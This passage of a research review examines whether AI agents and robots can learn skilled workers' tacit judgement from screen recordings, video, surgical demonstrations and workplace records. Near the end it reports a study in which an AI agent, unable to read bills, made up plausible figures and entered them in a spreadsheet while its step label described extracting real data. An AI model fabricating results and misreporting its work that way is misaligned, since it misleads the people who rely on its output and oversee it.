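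When GPT-5.5 was given only one kind of evidence, a plain list of actions, with entries like "click the Search button", led to better skills than the video did. Neither worked as well as the full evidence. If this result holds up, a company that wants to teach its agents a procedure should save the interface labels, which take up almost no space, before it tries to improve the video quality.

These differences were measured on only 64 tasks, so their exact size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 without a skill got full marks on 23% of the original tasks and 38% of the altered ones, even though the two sets are supposed to be alike.

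### Unwritten or unwritable?

The agent never saw the recordings, so whatever it gained from them fitted into a page or two of text. One task was to book a restaurant for ten people, look up three others as a fallback, save the best two as favourites, and only then confirm the booking. The skill for this task includes reminders to recheck the date and party size after each search, because the form may have reset to its defaults, and to open the list of reservations at the end to check that the booking is there. With this skill, GPT-5.5 scored 100. With guidance that two earlier methods extracted from the same recording, it made the booking but left the fallback unfinished, and scored 55.

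Anybody who had used the site could have written those reminders down, which makes them relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. The recording captured them without anyone having to think of them, which is very useful when experts leave out so much. But the method passes everything through text, so if the demonstrators also had skill that they couldn't have put into words, this experiment would have missed it.

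The one part of the task that called for some judgement was choosing the "top two" fallback restaurants the person asked for. The same skill has the agent sort the list by "Top Rated" and save the first two that qualify. This is a sensible reading of the request, but a high rating is a proxy for what the person wants. Someone choosing a place for an office party of ten might care more about noise, parking, or whether a colleague with a nut allergy can eat there.

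Another task asked the agent to move one card on a planning board from "Todo" to "In Progress", choosing whichever was the "most sensible next step". The marking scheme checked that the agent had opened the right board, picked a card and moved it, but not whether the choice was sensible. In the altered version of the task, the researchers dropped the word "sensible" and just asked the agent to move exactly one card. An agent that had learned good judgement from the recording would have scored the same as one that picked a card at random.

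### Missing steps and missing taste

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 tasks in Google Slides. Of these, 43 had vague instructions, such as "make this slide look more professional", and 42 had instructions that spelled out what to do. The model tried each task with no demonstration, with a flat list of the demonstrator's actions, and with the same actions grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool".

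On the vague tasks, it passed 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with the flat list and 90.7% with the grouped one. On the precise tasks, it passed between 85.7% and 88.1% with or without a demonstration. This suggests that a recording adds little once the instruction is complete. The two sets contained different tasks, though, and none of these experiments compared a recording with instructions that the demonstrator had written for the same task.

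With the grouped demonstrations, the model completed six vague tasks that it had failed without them. These included adding a question-and-answer slide at the end, duplicating a slide, and putting contact details on a slide that had no space for text. The instructions were vague about procedure rather than matters of taste, and the demonstrations supplied the missing information about which keys or menus to use.

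Demonstrations didn't help on the tasks that involved taste. The model passed "look professional" in all three runs without a demonstration, but only once with the flat list and twice with the full grouped format. It failed to make the body text easier to read in any condition. The tests accepted any reasonable change, so they couldn't detect whether the model had learned what "professional" meant to the demonstrator, which is what Xing and colleagues say a demonstration is good for conveying.

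Tencent's Hy Frontier Team reported larger gains in *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that follows a demonstration one subtask at a time and can depart from it when the screen looks different. On 33 long office tasks, a single demonstration raised the share the agent completed perfectly from 17.2% to 35.4%. But the demonstrations were recordings of a stronger AI agent doing the same tasks, so although the gains show that a worked example helps, they aren't evidence about what human recordings contain.

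The team also used human recordings, along with relevant online tutorials, for ten very long tasks, mostly building small video games. The average score rose from 76.8% to 81.2%. Scores rose on four tasks, fell slightly on three, and were already perfect on the other three. The team collected another 45 human recordings, each of a task related to the target but different from it. Using these would be a much better test of whether know-how carries over, but apart from a ten-task pilot, the team has left that test for later.

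One of the game tasks shows what a recording can add. The agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right bullet but attached it to the copy of the character in the current level instead of the template from which the game makes every copy. The two operations look almost identical on the screen, so the agent treated the task as finished. The demonstration showed someone opening the template first. An experienced developer does this without thinking, but could also have explained it in one sentence.

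### Does the agent need to see the pictures?

*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that screenshots from video tutorials helped an agent in ways that the accompanying text did not. The agent searches YouTube for tutorials on its task, cuts them into short segments, each with a stated objective, and picks at most one segment to consult before each action. On 211 OSWorld-Verified tasks with at least one relevant video, it succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the same agent without videos. With only the text from the segments, its success rate fell to 45.6%.

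Transcripts of what the presenters said made no difference to the agent's score (46.7%), and written tutorials from the web lowered it to 44.0%. So the agent learned more from watching the presenters use a program than from what they said, even though they were explaining it to people who wanted to learn it.

The difference between 50.3% and 46.8% is only about seven tasks, so none of this is certain. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that the screenshots contained anything that couldn't be written down. The text in those segments was only an objective and a list of actions, which a fairly small model had inferred from the video. The skills in *Work2Skill* came from stronger evidence and, in most cases, a stronger writer. They also described what the agent should see after each important step, and that kind of description can replace a picture better than a list of clicks can.

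All three teams that tested the format of demonstrations found that agents do better when a recording is divided into pieces. Xing and colleagues found that the headings alone accounted for the whole advantage of the structured format. Liu and colleagues' agent scored only 45.8% when it was given a whole video at once. The Tencent team shows its agent the details of the current subtask and only the titles of the rest, because an agent that sees everything loses track of where it is in the task.

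### How many recordings does a capable model need?

*Video PreTraining* used 70,000 hours of video to train a model from scratch to play Minecraft. Later projects start with models that have already learned a great deal about computers, and need far less video.

He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, began with 312 human trajectories. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest other reasonable actions at each step, then trained an open model on the human and suggested actions together. The resulting agent, PC Agent-E, did better on a benchmark of Windows tasks than both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the same open model trained only on the human trajectories. The human recordings kept the training close to what a competent person would do, and Claude's suggestions added variety that would otherwise have required recording many more people.

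Human recordings also add less as models become more skilled at using computers in general. In *Watch and Learn*, training on the videos raised the score of a model with almost no such skill from 1.9% to 13.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which saw a few of the videos' trajectories as examples, gained 1.6 points. The best system in that study reached 52.8% on OSWorld-Verified with the videos' help. By August 2026, according to *UI-Mate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% with no demonstrations.

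General ability can't replace local knowledge, such as which of a company's three expense portals is live, or that the finance team rejects receipts without a project code. GPT-5.5 gained more from skills on the everyday tasks than the weaker Qwen3.5-35B did, probably because it was better at picking out such details. One recording per procedure may be enough for this kind of knowledge, but somebody has to make a new one for each workplace, and again when the portal changes.

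It's less clear that a few hundred recordings would be enough to teach judgement. The alternative actions in PC Agent-E's training data were ones that Claude generated as reasonable, which is fine for finding a menu. If the demonstrator were an editor with unusual standards, the same method would dilute those standards by mixing her choices with a model's choices that don't reflect them.

### What happens to the editor's pause

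Researchers usually clean recordings before AI systems learn from them. The skill-writing guidelines in *Work2Skill* require the model to leave out retries and idle moments unless they show how to recover from an error, and one version of the instructions adds exploratory scrolling. The Tencent team's annotators removed redundant steps such as loops of error and correction. Liu and colleagues had a model delete actions that looked irrelevant, and without this step their agent's success rate fell from 50.3% to 46.6%.

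Deleting idle time, exploratory scrolling and retries from a recording is clearly right when the task is booking a restaurant, but in other work it can remove the signs of a person's judgement. When a magazine editor has doubts about the sixth paragraph, she slows down, scrolls back and reads it again. The recording shows her doubt only as idle time and scrolling, so a pipeline built for office procedures would delete it and keep her click on "Return to writer". Checkhov's days of tiny adjustments to a sapphire crystal would have looked like retries and been deleted too.

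Developers could keep these pauses in the training data, but Baker and colleagues found that models trained on idle time did nothing far too often. They cut the frames in which a player pressed no key and didn't move the mouse, about 35% of the total. A pause also has no label to show whether the editor was worried about the evidence or, say, answering the phone.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

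Many developers now fill this gap by having a language model write down what the person was thinking. OpenCUA, an open project for training computer-use agents, does this for a collection of human demonstrations. Song and colleagues report that the collection covers 22,000 tasks and took six months and more than $32,000 to make. For each step, a model is given the screen and the person's action, and writes reasoning that leads up to that action. The agent then learns to produce the reasoning before the action.

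This improves performance. Song and colleagues tested it on OSWorld-Verified by giving three models examples from tutorial videos in stages:

| Examples contain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no examples) | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Frames and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Frames, actions and reasoning | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

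The frames did not help by themselves. Adding the actions helped, and adding the reasoning helped slightly more, for all three models. The differences are small, but it's odd that the most useful part of a set of human demonstrations was the reasoning, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote.

The model that writes the explanations is given the person's action before it explains it, so its explanation always fits. It cannot tell a true reason from a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices in much the same way, but the model has even less information because it observes from outside. If the editor returns a draft because of the threatened lawsuit, and the lawyer's email never appeared on her screen, the model will probably write that she returned it because the middle section drags. An agent trained on this explanation would learn the wrong reason and state it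 confidently.

When the task is to find the right menu, a made-up reason does little harm, because there is usually only one sensible reason to open a menu and the result shows whether the agent got it right. In editorial work, several reasons can fit the same action but lead to different actions next time. A developer can't tell from a high score on OSWorld-Verified which reason the agent has learned.

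The editor could instead think aloud while being recorded, which should give reliable but incomplete reasons. This would be slower than having a model invent reasons, and she might still not mention the lawsuit if she knew her employer was keeping the recording.

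## Does video of physical work show the skill?

Software can log everything a person does on a computer, but no comparable tool exists for recording manual work. Cooks and surgeons work by touch as well as sight, and video doesn't record what they feel. But text conveys physical skill less well than any other kind, so video could add more here than anywhere else.

Robots have learned manual skills from recordings, including part of a gallbladder operation. They do best at tasks where anyone watching can tell whether the job was done. Video is much less useful for learning why the person recorded wanted that result, or what would have made them stop.

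### What the camera misses

Video from a colonoscopy shows the bowel wall stretching, but not the resistance the surgeon feels in her hand or the tension in her arm. A viewer can estimate some of this from its visible effects, much as people can tell a suitcase is heavy by watching someone lift it. The estimate is often too rough to act on. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

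An ordinary camera also doesn't record where the worker was looking or what she decided not to do. If a cook tastes the soup and adds no more salt, the video doesn't show whether she decided against it or forgot.

### What a coach can see

For *Ego-Exo4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2023) recorded some of these missing signals. They filmed 740 people in 13 cities dancing, climbing, cooking, repairing bicycles, practising CPR, making music and playing football or basketball. Each person wore glasses with a colour camera, two cameras for peripheral vision, two cameras pointed at the wearer's eyes, seven microphones and motion sensors. At least four more cameras filmed from around the room or pitch. The eye cameras give some evidence of the options people reject, such as when a climber looks at a hold and then reaches past it. The standard kit did not measure how hard anyone gripped or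 pushed.

The researchers then collected descriptions of the videos. People with no special expertise wrote down each action, and for one dance they noted that the dancer stepped forward while shimmying her shoulders. A dance teacher noticed that the dancer's hand was turned slightly inward and said the palm should face the ground.

That teacher was one of 52 coaches and instructors who commented on other people's performances. They watched each video once, then again, pausing about seven times a minute to explain what the person was doing well or badly and how it affected the result. They could also draw on the picture, and they scored each performance from 1 to 10. Altogether they recorded 117,812 comments.

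The coaches had only the video, so most of what they noticed must have been in it. Other viewers watched the same footage and missed it. So video does show some of the skill that seems to be missing from it, but only viewers who already have the skill can see it.

Some comments go beyond what the video shows. One coach gave a basketball player full marks, praised him for keeping his head up, and added, "He already knows where he's going to go." This is probably a good guess, but the coach could not see what the player was thinking. In about a tenth of the recordings, the performers explained themselves as they worked. Grauman and colleagues kept this to a minority because they expected talking to slow people down.

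Good commentary also takes a lot of time. The dataset contains 1,286 hours of video, but several cameras filmed each performance, and the performances last only about 220 hours. The coaches spent more than 6,000 hours on them, or roughly 27 hours for each hour of activity. That is not much less than the 30 to 35 hours that surgical researchers needed for interviews, although each video got comments from two to five experts.

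### Can a model see what the coach sees?

A developer could save that time by having a model write the commentary, as models already make up reasons for people's clicks. The model would first have to see well, and current models still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with questions about text.

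The 73% depends on the mix of questions, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The test also uses still images rather than video. *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose 2,876 questions are all easy for people, found consistent weaknesses in models' visual tracking too. Neither test measures anything like a dance teacher's ability to judge movement. But if a model can miscount steaming mugs in a still picture, developers should check its judgments about a moving dancer's palm before they train on them.

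A robot can learn to move its hand in response to a picture without being able to describe the picture, just as a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how.

### Learning from other people's hands

The main difficulty with this approach is that video of people contains no instructions for a robot's motors. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in three stages.

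The training data was 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, factories, shops and schools. Software estimated how the camera moved and where 21 points on the hand were in each frame, then converted these into joint positions for a robot hand that can move in 22 independent ways. This step recovers actions from video, as the Minecraft researchers did when they inferred keypresses. A model then learned to predict the person's next movements from the picture and a written instruction.

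In the second stage, people and a robot did similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras, which produced about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. Finally, the researchers steered the robot by remote control through each test task, 100 times for most tasks and 20 times for the easiest, and trained the model on those demonstrations.

The tests were hard by the standards of robotics. The robot had to roll up a T-shirt, slide one card off a tight deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. Training on the human video raised average task completion by more than 55% compared with a model trained without it. On most tasks, it also worked better than training on the small matched dataset alone, even though the hand positions in the video were noisy estimates.

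More video kept helping. Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and found that prediction error followed a simple rule:

error ≈ a − b × log(hours of video)

Each doubling of the video cuts the error by about the same amount. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces it about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much additional video. Performance on the real robot also rose with each increase in video, starting from an average completion score of 0.30 out of 1 at 1,000 hours.

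*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes two other projects. Dyna-2 trained on a million hours of human video, and HumanScale found that human video can be better than robot recordings of the same length for the first stage of training. *Open-HumanWAM* itself found that variety in the video matters as well as quantity.

It is less clear what the robots are learning. *EgoStudy* (2026) points out that most of this research reports a single figure for prediction error, which does not show which parts of dexterity improve or whether a lower error makes a robot better at real tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that lower error was strongly correlated with better performance on real tasks, but they tested only five tasks, with about 20 trials per task for most methods. *EgoStudy* also found that detailed written captions lowered the error on robot data.

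The robot recordings are a small part of the data, but the method depends on them because they connect the human movements to this particular robot's body. A robot can sense the position of its own joints, but the videos contain no such signal for the person, so the model had to train on them with that input left blank. After the second stage, a single robot demonstration was enough for the robot to fold shirts with up to 88% success, although the second-stage data had already included folding.

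### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg thinks the shortage of robot data is much more serious than this makes it sound. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The biggest set of robot recordings he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, matching the text and image data would take about 100,000 years.

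Goldberg considers two shortcuts and rejects both for now. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover finger movements from it precisely enough. Simulated robots can practise endlessly, and this works for walking and flying. But simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, so the robots then fail with real objects. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, and save the data they record on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages.

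Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang expect the approach behind chatbots to produce capable humanoid robots within a few years, a view The Robot Report contrasts with Goldberg's. Roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich have also debated whether the answer is more data or more engineering, according to *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs*. Goldberg accepts that data will eventually be the answer, but he expects it to take longer than Musk and Huang do.

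The later results weaken his case against video, since noisy estimates of hand positions did help real robots, though the footage came from cameras that people wore and is easier to use than most of YouTube. The results don't close the gap as he measures it, because a million hours is only about 114 years. But that measure assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A robot evidently needs less for any one job, if human video plus a few hours of robot data is enough to get it using tongs. A robot that could do any job might need far more.

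### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

Surgery avoids part of this problem because many surgeons already operate through a robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the instruments copy her hand movements. A recording can therefore include the exact movements as well as the video, and a system that learns from it can use the same instruments.

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such recordings to train a robot to do one stage of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to put three clips on the duct that carries bile and three on the artery that supplies blood, then cut both. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. They total only about 20 hours, because each demonstration covers one of 17 small steps and lasts about four seconds.

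Every three seconds, the system's planner uses the latest images to choose an instruction in words, for example to place the second clip on the left tube. A second model turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

The planner also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, replaces the normal instruction with a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To teach this, the researchers deliberately put the instruments in the wrong place and recorded how to recover, whereas the teams who made screen recordings mostly deleted mistakes. People can also correct the robot aloud, and the system learned from verbal corrections in a further round of training, which is closer to how Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists.

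The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen before. Healthcare in Europe reports that it also worked when the researchers changed its starting position or added dye that looked like blood. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, but moved more smoothly. People still had to load the clips and change the tools.

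Corrections probably account for much of the robot's success. Eight operations of 17 steps each add up to 136 steps, and a robot that got each step right 99% of the time but couldn't retry would finish all eight operations only about one time in four. The project page for *SRT-H* shows the robot missing its grip, overshooting a tube, and trying to clip both tubes at once, and recovering each time. The planner was right 95% of the time about whether to correct, but only 70% of the time about which of 18 corrections to use. It could recover from a wrong choice because it looked again three seconds later.

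Eight operations are also too few to show that the robot is safe. A robot that failed 30% of the time would have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The recordings include the position and angle of each instrument but no measurement of force, so they contain very little of what the surgeon feels. In most of the cutting demonstrations the scissors never closed, because the researchers wanted to reuse the tissue. They added the closing movement to the data afterwards. The robot succeeded anyway, perhaps because a camera can show whether a clip is in the right place.

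The demonstrations came from two research assistants trained by a surgical resident. They didn't need a surgeon's judgement, because the experiment had removed most of the situations that call for it. Before recording began, someone had cleared away the surrounding tissue so that both tubes were visible. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed or the artery branched. The tubes were labelled "left" and "right" in the training data, so the robot never had to work out which was the duct and which was the artery.

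In a real operation, the surgeon does have to work that out, and stop if she can't. Axel Krieger, who leads the research, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot. If that surgeon paused because the anatomy worried her, the recording would be as hard to interpret as the editor's pause. Footage from inside the abdomen also wouldn't show why the patient's gallbladder should come out. The patient and surgeon decided that before the recording began, based on the patient's symptoms, her scans and how much risk she was willing to accept.

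## Do workplace records carry the judgement of skilled workers?

A company that runs its customer support by chat already has a full record of what its best workers told customers. Offices routinely produce similar records, such as messages, support tickets, drafts and code reviews. These records cover years of work, compared with a few minutes in a typical screen recording, and they show people doing their jobs rather than demonstrating them. They often also include what happened afterwards.

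Workplace records can help less skilled people work more like the best, and they probably help AI systems too. It is much less clear that they pass on judgement, because researchers have mostly measured the benefit in speed, customer ratings and tests passed.

### Learning from the best support workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' questions by chat for a large American business software company. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The best workers asked more questions before suggesting a fix, so they wasted less time on the wrong problem.

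An outside firm used GPT-3, an early large language model, to build an AI assistant for these workers. The firm trained the model on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers, then trained the model further to favour empathetic, professional replies. During live chats, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

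The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people could teach staff to use it, so colleagues on the same team got it at different times. The researchers could therefore compare how workers' results changed after they got the assistant with changes over the same months among people without it. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison. But the effects on speed were almost identical when the researchers used the date each worker's team first got access instead of the worker's own date.

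Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. Nearly all of this gain came from speed, since the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction barely changed. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more an hour, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. New workers learned faster, doing as well after two months with the assistant as people who had worked without it for more than six.

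The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers test whether workers had learned anything from it. Workers who had used it for three months still finished chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only one month, or had mostly ignored its suggestions, were hardly any faster. So workers do seem to have kept some of the skill. But outages were rare, and the researchers had no chat-by-chat data on whether workers solved the problem. They could measure only how long chats took, so they couldn't distinguish workers who had become more skilled from workers who had learned to hurry.

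### Was it tacit knowledge?

In one abstract of *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe what the AI assistant spread as "potentially tacit knowledge". In another, they call it "best practices", which is a more modest claim because a company can usually write its best practices down.

There is some support for the idea that workplace records carry skilled workers' judgement. Nobody gave the model rules for when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer, so it had to learn these from examples. Less skilled workers with the assistant also came to write more like the most skilled workers, whose own writing changed less. Software scored how similar two people's chats were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Among workers with the assistant, the similarity between the least and most skilled rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a large change, given that a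 top worker's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived scored only 0.67.

However, both groups were taking suggestions from the same assistant, which would probably have made their chats more alike whatever it had learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Parts of the improvement also have simpler explanations. Workers wrote more fluent English, especially those in the Philippines. They saved the most time on moderately rare problems. They would otherwise have had to search for answers to these, so a link to the right document was probably most useful there.

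The biggest difficulty is how the company defined a good worker. It judged staff on speed, the share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction, and the researchers ranked workers' skill by combining the same three measures. Suppose one worker often noticed that a customer's payroll trouble came from a bad bookkeeping habit, and spent an extra twenty minutes explaining how to fix it. The customer might avoid a much worse problem the following year, but the worker would look slow. An assistant trained to favour quick, successful chats would probably learn less from her than from a colleague who fixed the immediate problem and moved on. The researchers could not tell from the study whether the assistant had learned her kind of judgement or discarded it.

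Whether an AI assistant appears to improve customer service can depend on the measure used. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave randomly chosen support workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats got shorter and customers rated them more highly, but the number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

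The top-rated fifth of Alibaba's workers got worse on both measures, even though they used the assistant less than others. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers switched between simultaneous chats. If so, part of their skill was managing their attention, which a transcript of a single chat would not show.

### Can a model explain experts better than they can?

Researchers can also look for tacit knowledge by comparing what experts do with what they can explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for mathematics tutoring. It uses short online exchanges that each end with a child's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step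 guide.

Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, read 320 of the exchanges and write its own guide. It also wrote a guide from the exchanges that was limited to three steps, and another without seeing any exchanges. About 90 people who had never tutored mathematics then used each guide to respond to children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies out of 10 for usefulness and caring.

| Guide the novices used | How far they scored below experts |
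|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without the exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the exchanges, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Expert tutors' own | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the exchanges, in any format | −0.09 |

This study includes a comparison that *Work2Skill* lacks, with advice that a model writes without seeing any records. The records helped only when the model could choose its own format.

They taught less than the paper's title suggests. Novices' replies were clearly more caring with the model's best guide than with the experts' guide, but not clearly more useful. Tutors using the model's guide were always supposed to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. The experts' guide listed encouragement as one of ten strategies to choose from, so tutors could still decide whether a child needed it at that moment, as a good tutor does.

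Replies may have scored higher simply for following the rule. When GPT-4o wrote its own replies using this guide, it scored them well above the experts' replies. The guide may have improved on the experts, or GPT-4o may rate encouragement more highly than they do. Either way, outscoring an expert is poor evidence that a model has learned the expert's judgement.

### What company records contain

Readers of a magazine see the articles it published. Its internal records also show the rejected drafts, the argument about whether to trust a source, whom the editor asked for advice, and what everyone agreed when the assignment turned out to be unclear. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that AI developers want internal messages because they show how teams coordinate and resolve ambiguity. Some developers now buy the archives of failed companies, partly to build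 practice environments for AI agents.

Each kind of record preserves something different:

- **Messages** show who asked whom, who disagreed, and how people interpreted a vague request.
- **Tickets** describe a problem as someone first reported it, along with the attempts to fix it that didn't work.
- **Document revisions** show what an author wrote first and what changed after a reviewer objected.
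- **Code histories** contain every saved change to a program, often with the request that led to it and the reviewers' comments.

Researchers have studied workplace records most closely in software. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) points out that a program's files show only its current state. A pull request, a proposed change with a description and room for discussion, links what somebody wanted to the edits they made.

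The reasons for a code change are often scattered across several records. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) found some reasoning in 61 of 63 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each change. But those messages contained only 16% of the sentences explaining why a change was needed. Most were in pull requests and issues, which are a software project's tickets. A developer who trained a model only on code and commit messages would leave out most of the reasons.

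Chat records are less complete. *Rationale in Development Chat Messages* (2017) found proposed solutions for 79% of the issues that a software team raised in its chat. Only about half of those issues had an identifiable decision, and about half of those decisions had an identifiable argument for the chosen solution. So the chat contained both a decision and a reason for it for roughly one issue in five. One developer suggested moving a discussion out of the chat: "Probably best if we discuss this in the meeting".

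Reasons that workers give in messages while making a decision have an advantage over those that experts give in interviews. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, calls an expert's account of her own judgement a "lossy reconstruction". An editor who messages a colleague while deciding whether to hold an article has less to reconstruct. But she is writing to someone she works with, so she may put tact before honesty.

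Corrections also record workers' judgement, often without the reasons for it. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, give the example of a support worker who replaces an AI system's reply with one that grants a customer an exception for hardship. The company can save both replies and train its next assistant to prefer the worker's. But the two replies alone don't show why this customer's hardship justified an exception, so the assistant could learn to grant exceptions too freely or to the wrong people.

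### Behaviour or private text?

Most of these records are text. A language model could learn from a company's messages the same way it learns from a web page, if the company let it. So the difference between learning from text and learning from behaviour is partly whether the text is public or private.

Programmers have already made much of their private text public. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model trained partly on 74 million commits from 140,000 public software projects. Wikipedia also publishes its revisions and its editors' arguments, but few magazines publish their rejected drafts, and few employers publish what a hiring panel said about the candidates. Programmers' public records may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly at programming, along with how easy programs are to test.

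Private text could fill some gaps that a screen recording leaves. The magazine's email archive would contain the lawyer's email about the threatened lawsuit, the writer's earlier thin drafts, and the notes that got him to improve them. It would still lack anything the editor never typed, such as her unease at the sixth paragraph.

Researchers who want to publish their data can seldom use real company messages, so some invent them. For *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the daily chat of an imaginary engineering company from a list of scripted events. *SlackBench* (2026) uses simulated research projects, and the best of the 33 AI systems tested on it got about 80% right. These benchmarks test whether an AI system can find and combine facts in a workplace's records, but they provide little evidence of how much judgement real records contain, because people in a scripted conversation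 disagree only where the script requires it.

### People and AI agents doing the same work

Records of the work itself let researchers compare methods as well as results. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded the screens and actions of 48 freelancers, three on each of 16 tasks. They also recorded four AI agents doing every task. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included designing a logo and copying figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet.

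People took an average of 981 actions per task and the agents took 34, so the researchers had a language model group the actions into named steps. Of these steps, 83% matched between people and agents, almost always in the same order. But people mostly worked in visual programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even design.

On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88% less time. People charged about $25 per task on average, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate. The agents' work was much worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. When one agent couldn't read the bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in the spreadsheet. These agents date from 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the difference in quality is probably smaller now.

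The invented numbers matter for anyone who plans to train on such records, because the names of the steps often just repeated the instructions. One name described a script that extracts data from five receipts, when the agent had made the data up. Grouping thousands of clicks into steps makes a recording much easier to learn from, but it can also hide whether anyone did the work.

People also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three people who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent designed only for a laptop. Wang and colleagues attributed this to experience with employers who expect it. The choice shows some judgement about what a client wants, but it is visible in the finished pages, so a developer could learn it without recording anyone.

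When the researchers gave an agent the steps people had followed with the bills, it read the bills one at a time and got the task right. Similar help made no difference in a data-analysis task, where the agent already knew the steps but got stuck trying to find the files. These are single examples, but they fit the experiments with screen recordings, where demonstrations mainly supplied missing steps.

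### What happens when companies train on their own records?

No public result isolates how much a company's records of skilled people at work improve an AI model. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a version of Gemini that Google trained on about a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of its internal data. Besides code and documentation, this data included reviewers' comments paired with the edits that resolved them, snapshots of programmers' editing sessions, and timelines of the tools programmers used, the searches they ran and the documents they opened.

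Over seven working days in September 2025, Google tested the model on 29,000 developers, who didn't know which version they had. Developers using it needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation than those using ordinary Gemini. They also accepted 4.5% more of the suggested changes, and the code they accepted was 17% more likely to remain in the final version.

This is a large and careful test, but it doesn't show which data helped. Kini and colleagues tried different mixtures on smaller models and don't report what each type of data contributed. Ordinary Gemini struggled with Google's internal build rules and imports, which a model could learn from code and documentation without any record of how people worked. The paper also doesn't compare the model with one that looks up internal documents when it needs them. One dataset of step-by-step reasoning made the model worse at using tools. The team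 had made at least one dataset of this kind by reconstructing plausible steps behind old code changes, because nobody had recorded the real ones.

Results from other companies are mixed. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, says on the website for Fin, its AI support agent, that it trained a model on millions of support interactions. VentureBeat reports that the model resolved 73.1% of customers' problems without human help, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Intercom also built its model specifically for customer service, so the records may not explain the whole difference.

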